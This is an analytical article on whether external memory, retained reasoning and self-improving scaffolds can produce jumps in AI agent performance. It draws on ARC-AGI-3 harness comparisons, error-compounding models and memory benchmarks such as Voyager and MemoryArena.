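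A later result shows that a model can be universal without being useful. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used untrained networks with random weights and trained only a code that translated a universal system's symbols into inputs for the network and translated the outputs back. For networks above a certain size, they could find a code with which the network applied all 1,857 rules correctly. These networks write gibberish, but by this standard they are as universal as a trained model. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes models easier to program, in particular by letting people use ordinary language.

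The proofs also assume unlimited storage and time, and a model that makes no mistakes. More importantly for the question of a future jump, any agent that can write files and read them back already has the kind of store the theory requires, even if it is as crude as the "memories" directory in He's example. Such an agent is already universal in theory, so a better memory system may make the store far more useful but can't add universality.

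### Small gains over many steps

Real agents do make mistakes, and the earlier example of a 100-step job showed how even rare ones add up. In general, if an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the task length $H$ that an agent completes with probability $s$:

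$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Steps the agent gets right | Chance of completing 200 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 37% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 steps |

Accuracy per step differs by less than one percentage point between the first and last rows, but the agent goes from usually failing the 200-step task to usually completing it. This is because errors fall from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, which makes the task length the agent completes half the time about ten times longer. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. If an agent's error rate halved every year, its score on a test of single steps would seem to have almost stopped improving, while the tasks it could complete kept doubling in length.

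External memory can prevent some errors by keeping details that compaction would lose, and tests can catch others. An agent that starts in the first row of the table moves to the second if it uses tests to catch and fix half of its errors, and to the third if it catches and fixes nine in ten.

Saving work can help even if $p$ stays at 99%. Suppose the agent divides the 200 steps into ten stages of 20, saves its work after each stage, and has a test that always detects a failed stage. It completes a stage on the first attempt 82% of the time. If it can retry each failed stage once from the last saved copy, it completes a stage 97% of the time and the whole task 71% of the time, up from 13%. This assumes the second attempt is independent of the first, which is optimistic if the agent failed because it misunderstood the problem.

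### Are the steps independent?

The assumption of a constant, independent chance of error is doubtful in general. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn, whose number the model had to add to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

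To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did. Larger models coped better with length but were still sensitive to errors in the history, while models trained to reason before answering were not. Removing old turns from the context also reduced the problem, but asking models to check their own answers did not completely solve it. These results suggest that notes full of earlier mistakes could lower $p$, and that choosing what to leave out of the context can matter as much as choosing what to keep in external memory.

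The philosopher Toby Ord applied the constant-error model to agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Under this model, the task length an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that it was only a sixth to a quarter of that length. Ord has since concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

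Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't settle whether an agent becomes more reliable during a task. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half, and these rates never change. Its average success rate is 66% for 50-step tasks, 42% for 200 steps and 34% for 400. The curve flattens only because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are from the easier half, but it would look the same if the agent became more reliable late in a task.

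Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models. When a task was twice as long, the models made more errors on the same first steps. The longer task came with longer lists, which seemed to account for the largest part of the increase. If this holds for ordinary work, a scaffold could raise $p$ by showing the model only what it needs for the current step, though Zhao did not test that.

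### How scoring can create a jump

Pass-or-fail scoring can make progress look sudden even on short tasks. In 2022, researchers described "emergent abilities", skills that were missing in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness often came from the scoring. Suppose a five-digit answer counts only if all five digits are right. If models of increasing size get 50%, 80% and 95% of the digits right, they get 3%, 33% and 77% of the answers right. Giving credit for each digit would show much steadier progress.

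Scoring doesn't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two exam-style benchmarks by the probability they gave to the right answer. This measure is continuous, but it still began to improve only after the models' average error at predicting text fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however its answers are scored.

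A memory system can produce a real threshold too. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* gives the example of a question that depends on a chain of facts, none of which the model can work out for itself. If the question needs ten facts, the agent has to guess when the system can fetch only nine, but has everything it needs once the system can fetch ten. Going from nine to ten would look like a breakthrough on a benchmark made up entirely of ten-fact questions, but it would be a modest gain on a mix of questions.

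### The memo argument

In the same paper, Xu, Dai and Zhang make the main theoretical case against relying on stored text. They argue that the model's own competence stays fixed however good its notes become. They compare an agent's memory to a diary, where a lesson helps only if the owner thinks to look it up, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a claim about how much experience each kind of learner needs. Suppose a field has $k$ basic concepts, such as drugs, and the task is to predict what happens when any two of them are combined. There are $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs. The agent has stored the right answers for $n$ pairs and gets all of those right. For the others it must reason from the examples in its notes. The crucial assumption is that its accuracy on these new pairs never rises above some ceiling $a$. Its overall accuracy is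 then at most

$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)a$$

To reach a target accuracy of $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error rate one is willing to accept, it needs at least this many stored answers:

$$n_R = \frac{1-\delta-a}{1-a}\,N$$

With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs. If the ceiling is 50% and the target is 90%, the agent needs 3,960 stored answers, or four-fifths of all pairs. With 200 drugs it needs 15,920.

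A learner that can change its weights may be able to learn the rule behind the answers instead. By a standard result in learning theory, the number of examples it needs is at most of the order of

$$n_P = O\!\left(\frac{d\log(1/\delta)+\log(1/\beta)}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the accepted risk that learning misses the target, and $d$ measures the complexity of the set of rules the learner chooses from. The number of drugs does not appear in the formula, so if the rule is no more complex for 200 drugs than for 100, this learner needs no more examples, while the agent with stored answers needs four times as many.

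In the paper's worked example, a rule multiplies two numbers, adds a secret constant, and takes the remainder after dividing by a prime. Suppose the prime is 101 and the numbers 5 and 8 give 57. Since 5 times 8 is 40, the constant must be 17, and the learner can now answer for every other pair. An agent that only looked up stored pairs would need most of the possible pairs.

But an agent with a calculator could also work out the 17, write the rule in its notes and answer every pair from then on. Xu and colleagues accept that their claim no longer holds if the model can infer the rule from its context well enough to reach the target. They did not test leading models to see how often the ceiling exists in practice. The comparison also assumes that the learner that changes its weights searches a suitable set of rules, which ordinary training may not do. The argument is therefore strong against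 notes that record individual cases, but much weaker against notes that contain general rules or working programs.

Whether such notes count as learning depends partly on the definition. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats stored text and other external objects, along with weights, as carriers of continual learning. The more important question is whether agents with fixed weights can keep up as their work changes.

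### When the weights have to change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model, mostly using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two revise text and leave the weights unchanged. GEPA rewrites the instructions in the prompt, and ACE edits a playbook of advice. Four others, including SDFT and GRPO, retrain the weights. SDFT uses the model's previous version as a teacher to keep it from drifting too far, and GRPO rewards correct answers. The last two compress information into small additions or temporary changes to the model, and did little to help it learn new tasks.

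| What the model faced | Methods that revise text | Methods that retrain weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated subjects in turn: tool use, finance and biology | GEPA improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage | SDFT finished at or above its starting score in all three |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 | GEPA scored highest on changed facts but got worse on unchanged ones | GRPO improved slightly on changed facts without getting worse on the others |
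| Company reports from 2015 to 2020, from which to predict whether the share price would rise | ACE did better on past years but failed on later ones | SDFT reached about 62% on later years, but GRPO got worse |
| Chains of three linked actions in Gmail | ACE raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, from 32.4% to 46.5% | Training on a stronger agent's successful runs raised Qwen3-8B from zero to 40% |

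The paper concludes that revising prompts is not enough in most of these settings, and that different kinds of change need different methods. This is evidence against the idea that one growing page of advice can replace training, but weaker evidence about external memory in general, because none of the eight methods was a searchable archive. GEPA and ACE carried a single text from one subject to the next. An agent could instead keep a separate file for each subject and open only the relevant one, which might avoid much of the forgetting.

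Some of the results are also uncertain. Many of the Wikipedia changes affected only formatting. When the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit, the damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared, and most methods learned almost nothing about the changed facts. In the Gmail experiment, they did not hold back any chains for testing, so ACE's playbook may have contained advice from the chains used to test it. A small model that answers without reasoning first may also be much worse at using notes than the leading models of late 2026.

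The Gmail results also show how far real tasks can depart from the formula $p^t$. After training, Qwen3-8B completed 60% of the one-step tasks. If every step had the same chance of success, it would have completed 22% of the three-step chains and 8% of the five-step chains, but it completed 40% and 20%. However, the longer chains were different tasks, not repetitions of the shorter ones.

### Level jumps, rate changes and thresholds

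In theory, a level jump can occur when an agent first gets a store or a reliable test. In the example with saved stages, adding the test and the saved copies immediately raises the success rate from 13% to 71%, where it stays until something else improves. The size of the jump depends on how many of the agent's failures the new tool can prevent.

Notes would change the rate of improvement only if they kept reducing errors as they accumulated. Suppose ten recurring mistakes cause nine-tenths of an agent's failures. Notes about those ten could make the tasks it can complete ten times longer, but later notes would add little. If each month's notes halved the remaining errors, the length would double every month without a new model. Both outcomes are mathematically possible, but under the memo argument's assumptions, each stored case adds the same small amount to accuracy. Lasting acceleration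 would therefore have to come from notes that contain rules or programs, or that help the agent find better ones.

Threshold effects explain sudden jumps in capability with the fewest assumptions. If an agent's error rate per step falls steadily from 2% to 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%, its chance of completing a 200-step task rises from 2% to 13%, 37% and 61%. An employer who needs the agent to succeed more than half the time could use only the fourth version.

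## The ARC-AGI-3 tests: one model with more and less memory

The most direct way to find out what memory contributes is to test the same model with more and less of it. OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI benchmarks, both did this in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. They varied how much of its earlier reasoning an agent could still read when choosing its next move. This retained reasoning preserves what the agent has worked out while the weights stay fixed, as external memory does, though it is not external memory in the narrow sense of a file or database.

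### Games without instructions

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules the player should have learned earlier. The foundation had ten people try each game and kept it only if at least two finished every level.

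The score depends on how many moves the agent makes compared with a typical person:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{moves by a typical person}}{\text{moves by the agent}}\right)^2$$

A cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the testers stop it. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last level is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth. Only moves in the game are counted, so extra reasoning doesn't lower the score.

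Forgetting can therefore lower the score a lot. Suppose a person needs 20 moves for a level. An agent that remembers what the keys do might also need 20, but one that uses 12 more moves to test them again needs 32, and its score falls to 39%. Because the formula squares the ratio, a change in memory affects the score more than it affects the number of moves.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and reserves another 55 for its competition. Scores on the public and semi-private games are not interchangeable, and it is unclear which set is harder. The April paper calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder.

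### What GPT-5.6 Sol was forgetting

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this poor performance to the official harness.

For each move, Sol writes private reasoning and then a short visible reply containing the move. The harness kept the replies but discarded the reasoning. In the bucket game, the record would have shown Sol that it had pressed a key and the bucket had turned, perhaps with a brief comment, but not why it pressed the key, what it planned to do next or which theories it had already rejected. Sol had to work these out again on every move.

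The harness also deleted the oldest messages whenever the history grew beyond 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit allows only about 40 pictures of the grid. The first messages deleted were from the early levels, where the player is supposed to learn the rules.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, so plans and rejected theories carry over to the next move. The second is compaction, which OpenAI used instead of deleting the oldest messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch each time. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the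 average human tester scored 48%.

The squared formula makes this improvement look larger than it was. If Sol had finished the same levels as before, using about 41% fewer moves would have been enough to raise its score that much. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. OpenAI was also testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score.

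### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC Prize has no such interest, and it also found a large effect when it tested OpenAI's next major model on the semi-private games in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write in its visible replies. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. Each row of the table is a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies.

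| Reasoning effort | Score with visible notes only | Score with reasoning preserved | Approximate cost with visible notes only | Approximate cost with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
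| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best and worst scores are 45 points apart with visible notes only, but three points apart with reasoning preserved. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the three-point gap could be due to chance.

A likely explanation is that an agent with only its notes has to rebuild its understanding of the game before every move, so it does much better if it thinks hard each time. When earlier conclusions carry over, a little thinking per move can add up over the game. The 100% cap on scores may also hide part of the differences, so effort might still matter on harder games.

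The bottom row is puzzling because Astra's score rose by 61 points with reasoning set to "none", which should leave no private reasoning to preserve. If that setting does turn off all private reasoning, something else in the adapter must have helped, perhaps compaction or a fuller record of earlier moves. It is also odd that, when Astra had only its notes, it did better with no reasoning than with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain either result.

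The higher scores did not come from more computation. In cases Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, and across all runs it was about 3.7 times as fast. At maximum effort with the adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

### Astra's shorthand and its tools

Astra had only its notes to rely on, so it had to choose what to record, and it invented a compact notation. "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In a game with parts that extend and retract, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for the parts with colour numbers 8 and 10. "rotate=(49,18)" records where to click to turn something.

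The full grid has 4,096 cells, but each of these notes records only the few facts that matter for the next moves. Like written digits, the notes save the reader from having to work those facts out. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. It didn't test Astra with notes in plain sentences, so the effect of the notation is unknown. Even with these notes, Astra scored far lower than it did with its reasoning preserved.

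ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program called maze_solver.py, then one for combat and another that predicted where moving patrols would go. A fourth compared predictions with what had happened in the game. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

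### Better memory or better models?

Models were improving very quickly at the same time. The next table lists official scores of leading models on the semi-private games, without the adapter.

| When (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Around the end of July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
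| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

These scores are not strictly comparable because the test changed in April. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation made the human baseline less demanding by replacing the second-best person on each level with the median, raised the cap on level scores, and updated 15 of the public games. The changes made little difference to the March results. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25% under the old rules and 0.5% under the new ones.

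The standard harness seems to have kept its basic design. According to its April prompt, the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, and in September the model could still carry forward only what it put in its replies. It is less clear whether the limit of 175,000 characters remained. OpenAI described the limit in July, but ARC Prize's later descriptions of the harness do not mention it. If ARC Prize relaxed the limit before testing Astra, part of the increase from 7.8% to 62.7% came from memory. That change is very unlikely to explain most of the increase, because removing the limit and preserving Sol's reasoning together raised Sol's public score by only 25 points.

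At maximum effort, replacing Sol with Astra added about 55 points under the standard harness, and preserving Astra's reasoning added another 36. At low effort, preserving the reasoning added 80. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is right about the last step, from 62.7% to 99.9%. But Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, though on the public games, so Astra's near-perfect score also depended on the better model.

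One can also express the gain from memory in time, as AI Impacts does for other technologies. Official scores rose by 55 points between July and September, and at that pace a gain of 37 points would take about six weeks. Progress then slowed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score under the standard harness was still only 81.2% in December, so preserving Astra's reasoning was worth more than three months of model improvements. That is a large lead in this field, but far less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

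The gap in scores between the two harnesses had not closed by December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it.

Better memory probably would not have prevented some of the earlier failures. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored under 1%. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It remembered a version of this belief in the second level, where the theory no longer worked, and never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often named the right idea but then went back to wondering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize interpreted this as a weakness of the model, but an agent that loses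 its reasoning after every move might well behave the same way.

### Two self-improving scaffolds on one model

Keeping a model's reasoning is a fairly passive kind of memory. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a June 2026 test of a more active kind, a scaffold that rewrites itself during play. The agent can edit its own instructions, a store of facts, a library of skills written as small programs, and a set of helper agents. Each fact has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). From time to time, and whenever a level ends, a model called separately rereads the raw record of play and corrects all four parts.

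Karten and colleagues compared this scaffold with one based on Hermes, another agent that can save skills. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro with fixed weights and played each of the 25 public games once.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Moves on completed levels, relative to people | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |
| Total cost | $774 | $5,674 |

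Hermes finished more levels but got less than half the score, because a level that takes 15.3 times as many moves as a person needs scores only 0.4%. Hermes wrote many useful programs, such as ones for reading the grid and searching for routes, but usually as one-off scripts. Only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07%) saved a skill or a memory. Continual Harness made 62% of its moves using saved skills. In its best games, it explored during the first few levels and then finished the later ones with nearly full marks.

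Differences in the set-up account for part of the contrast. Continual Harness stopped playing a game once it had used more than five times the human number of moves on a level, while Hermes could continue for 10,000 moves. This rule kept very slow levels out of Continual Harness's average and lowered its costs. It probably doesn't explain the higher score, because levels that slow earn less than 4%, and stopping early also kept Continual Harness from trying later levels. But the two scaffolds differed in many other ways, and the team that built Continual Harness also set up Hermes. The result fits the idea that agents do better when they save and correct what they have learned, but it can't isolate that effect. It also shows that an agent may hardly use a memory it has been given.

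### Did memory add an ability or give one back?

OpenAI says Sol improved because its models learn in training to work with their earlier reasoning in view, which ChatGPT and Codex also preserve. If so, the official harness had removed earlier reasoning that Sol relied on, and the two settings restored it. The human testers, by comparison, could remember their own thinking from a moment earlier.

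ARC Prize defends the standard harness by saying that it supplies all the information needed to solve each game and treats every company's model alike. It expects a future general intelligence to manage with visible notes. But François Chollet, one of its founders, accepted part of OpenAI's case. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as saying that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, unlike harnesses built for the benchmark. The article also says ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, the models were not tested on equal terms.

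For these two settings, the evidence favours OpenAI's reading. Its customers already had both, so the sudden rise OpenAI published in July was in the measured score, and no agent in everyday use became three times better. The test resembles the one that temporarily kept English speakers from using number words. Taking an aid away from someone who has learned to depend on it shows how much they depend on it, but not how much it would help someone who had never had it. To measure that, researchers would have to train one model to work from visible notes alone and another to use preserved reasoning, and then compare them.

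There is a stronger case that scaffolds add capability when they turn experience into working programs. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 38.3% under OpenAI's settings.

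That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues replayed it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games in advance, and a harness that works on one game can fail on another. In the foundation's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

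The competition games are a stricter test, because entrants cannot see them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for agents that used an open model and kept confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single one. An earlier entry, which won first prize in June, had much less memory and continually deleted its oldest messages. ARC Prize reports that the winning team attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images. The team found that hand-made tools hurt performance. However, its agent worked in a live Python session, where stored variables may have preserved some information from the deleted messages.

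The games are also unusually well suited to agents that take notes. Their rules are fixed, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and a rule the agent has worked out correctly never goes out of date. When a plan works, the agent soon finds out because it finishes the level, though the theory behind the plan may still be wrong. In an office, a correct note about who approves expenses may become wrong within a few months, and nothing may reveal the mistake. People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes, and the official test starts each game without notes from the others. An agent can improve a lot between the first level and the last, but the scores don't measure whether its notes would still help after months of work.

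## Experiments that add a memory system to an agent

ARC-AGI-3 tests memory within a single game, but working agents need to carry knowledge across many sessions and retrieve the right piece when they need it. To test this kind of memory, researchers again keep the model fixed and change only the memory system. Results range from large gains to clear losses, depending largely on what the agent could already read without the memory. A memory system can help a lot if the agent would otherwise start from nothing, but it can add less if the agent can already reread its whole history. In that case, an agent that has to rely on extracts instead may even do worse.

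### What the systems write down

Most designs fall into five groups.

| Kind of memory | What it stores | When it stores it | How the agent finds it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Everything, word for word | All the time | It rereads the whole log |
| Searched fragments | The same log, cut into pieces | After each step or session | A search returns the few pieces closest to the current question |
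| Distilled lessons | Short facts or pieces of advice | After an exchange, or when a task succeeds or fails | A search returns the closest entries |
| Stored skills | Working programs or procedures, with descriptions | When a program has passed a check | A search matches the descriptions to the new task |
| Self-organized documents | Linked notes on topics the agent chooses | When new information arrives, with occasional tidying | The agent searches, opens files and follows links |

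The system in *ReasoningBank* (2025), which belongs to the third group, draws general strategies from successful and failed attempts. According to Du, most systems in commercial use combine several kinds of storage.

### Voyager's skill library

The best-known early system, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), stored skills as short programs. It used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools. GPT-4 chose its own next task, such as making a stone shovel, and wrote a program to do it. The game returned feedback, for example that the agent needed two more planks before it could make sticks, and GPT-4 revised the program. Once a separate GPT-4 call judged the task complete, the software added the program to a library. For each new task, the software looked up the five most relevant skills, and new programs could build on old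 ones.

The next table gives the average number of prompting rounds before the agent made its first tool of each kind. Each version had three runs of up to 160 rounds. AutoGPT was an earlier general-purpose agent.

| | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |
| Voyager without the library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
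| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |

The complete Voyager was 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT at reaching wooden tools. Du mistakenly gives this figure as the slowdown from removing Voyager's library. Without its library, Voyager was still 13 times as fast as AutoGPT, so most of its lead came from other parts of the scaffold, such as the way it chose tasks and checked its work.

The library helped more once Voyager had stored skills in it. Wang and colleagues moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and set four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. With its existing library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 but needed 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's library. The stored skills reduced the rounds Voyager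 needed by between a fifth and a half, though three attempts per task give only a rough estimate.

### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a later step may be impossible to get right without information from an earlier one, whereas Voyager could usually manage without its old skills. It has 701 tasks, each with about seven linked subtasks, and runs every subtask as a separate session. In the shopping tasks, an agent buys six products that have to be compatible. In the travel tasks, it plans a trip for a growing group, whose members may want to share dinner with another member or stay in a better hotel than theirs. The other tasks are web searches that add one clue at a time, and chains of results from mathematics and physics papers.

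Du reports that replacing an active memory system with a long context window cut task completion on this benchmark from over 80% to about 45%, but the paper He and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning does not contain this result. The best system in the paper's main comparison had an average success rate of only 20%.

In that comparison, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read its whole history, used one of five systems that summarize or reorganize it, or used one of four retrieval systems. The table shows the share of tasks it completed, averaged over the systems in each group.

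| Task | Whole history | Five memory systems | Four retrieval systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Group travel | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web search | 6% | 15% | 19% |
| Mathematics | 21% | 16% | 23% |
| Physics | 50% | 33% | 48% |

External memory clearly helped only in web search, where the record of a task averaged more than 120,000 tokens. He et al. also report gains in mathematics and physics, but there the retrieval systems scored about the same on average as an agent given the whole history, and the memory systems scored worse. The tests included only 40 mathematics tasks and 20 physics tasks, so small differences are weak evidence.

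Two of the paper's examples show why either approach can fail. In a shopping task, the agent had bought a compact soundbar and needed a television mount that worked with it, which meant an articulating mount rather than a low-profile one. The agent chose correctly when given the whole history, but bought the wrong mount when it relied on a word search that didn't return the soundbar's details. In a travel task, someone wanted a breakfast priced within 10% of another traveller's $48 lunch. Given the whole 20,000-character history, the agent missed the lunch price and chose a $19 restaurant. When a memory system condensed the history to 3,000 characters that included the price, the agent chose a $45 one.

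Distilled lessons did especially badly when a task needed exact facts. With ReasoningBank, the agent met almost none of the travel constraints, compared with 52% when it read its whole history. In a search for a Ghanaian doctor, the system supplied advice such as using several contextual clues and specialist databases. Such advice might help with the next search, but it doesn't include details like which hotel the agent has already booked.

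Perfect notes would not have been enough for this agent either. When the researchers gave it the correct result of each earlier subtask and a short description of the method, its success rate rose by 16 percentage points from 26% in mathematics, but by five points or less in shopping, travel and web search. The agent also struggled with long chains of dependent steps when it could read everything. In the travel tasks, it met 48% of the constraints that depended on no earlier choice. It met only 15% of those four links down a chain, even in cases where it had got the earlier links right.

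### Compared with no memory at all

MemoryArena's main comparison did not include an agent without memory. Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) tested one on 40 of MemoryArena's shopping tasks in *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*. Their baseline agent saw the general background and the current question but none of its earlier answers. They compared it with three memory systems, each of which could return up to three records per question. Mem0 extracts important facts, Hindsight adds a step of reflection, and Acontext turns past sessions into descriptions of skills. Three models attempted each task three times under each of the four conditions, for a total of 1,440 attempts.

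The table shows the average share of the six purchases that a model got right. The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, the average gain per task divided by how much the gains varied between tasks. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The paper gives effect sizes only for the overall results and for the larger gains of individual models.

| Model | No memory | Mem0 | Hindsight | Acontext |
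|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.8% | 34.3% (0.77) | 30.3% (0.62) | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.6% | 37.8% (0.47) | 37.5% (0.44) | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 22.8% | 25.6% | 23.3% |
| All three | 23.8% | 31.6% (0.79) | 31.1% (0.81) | 26.1% (0.41) |

Mem0 almost doubled GPT-5.5's progress but had no effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Hindsight's result with GPT-5.5 is less certain, because the software fell back on simple word matching at least once in every run. Waseem and colleagues call Acontext's small overall gain statistically significant in their results but not in their abstract.

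Retrieving more records did not necessarily help the models more. Acontext returned the most, about 15 per task, but by an automatic estimate the models used only 15% of them. Mem0 returned about 11, and the models used 84% of those when the search worked. Some of Acontext's records were generic skill descriptions that came with the software, which may partly explain why they helped so little.

On the full set of shopping tasks, He and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini got 58% of purchases right with its whole history, more than with any of the nine other systems. The two studies used different models and scoring, so their percentages are not comparable, but their conclusions are consistent. Extracts from the history work better than no history, but worse than the whole history when it is short enough for the model to use.

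In the 40-task study, agents without memory never got all six purchases right, and agents with Mem0 did so in 1.4% of attempts. If each purchase had an independent 32% chance of success, all six would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. That chance would have to be about 89% for an agent to complete half of its tasks.

### Does a stronger model gain more?

Very weak models seem to gain little because they can't use what they retrieve. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran MemoryArena's travel tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B and several kinds of memory. Every version scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with credit for partly satisfied constraints.

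Stronger models can use a memory better, but they can also use the whole history better. He et al. repeated part of their comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the whole history in view, it met 89% of the travel constraints, while GPT-5-mini met 52%. With the two retrieval systems tested, it met only 42% and 47%, slightly less than GPT-5-mini did. In web search, though, one of those retrieval systems raised its success rate from 6% to 35%. For a strong model, the value of external memory depended mostly on whether the history was too long to read.

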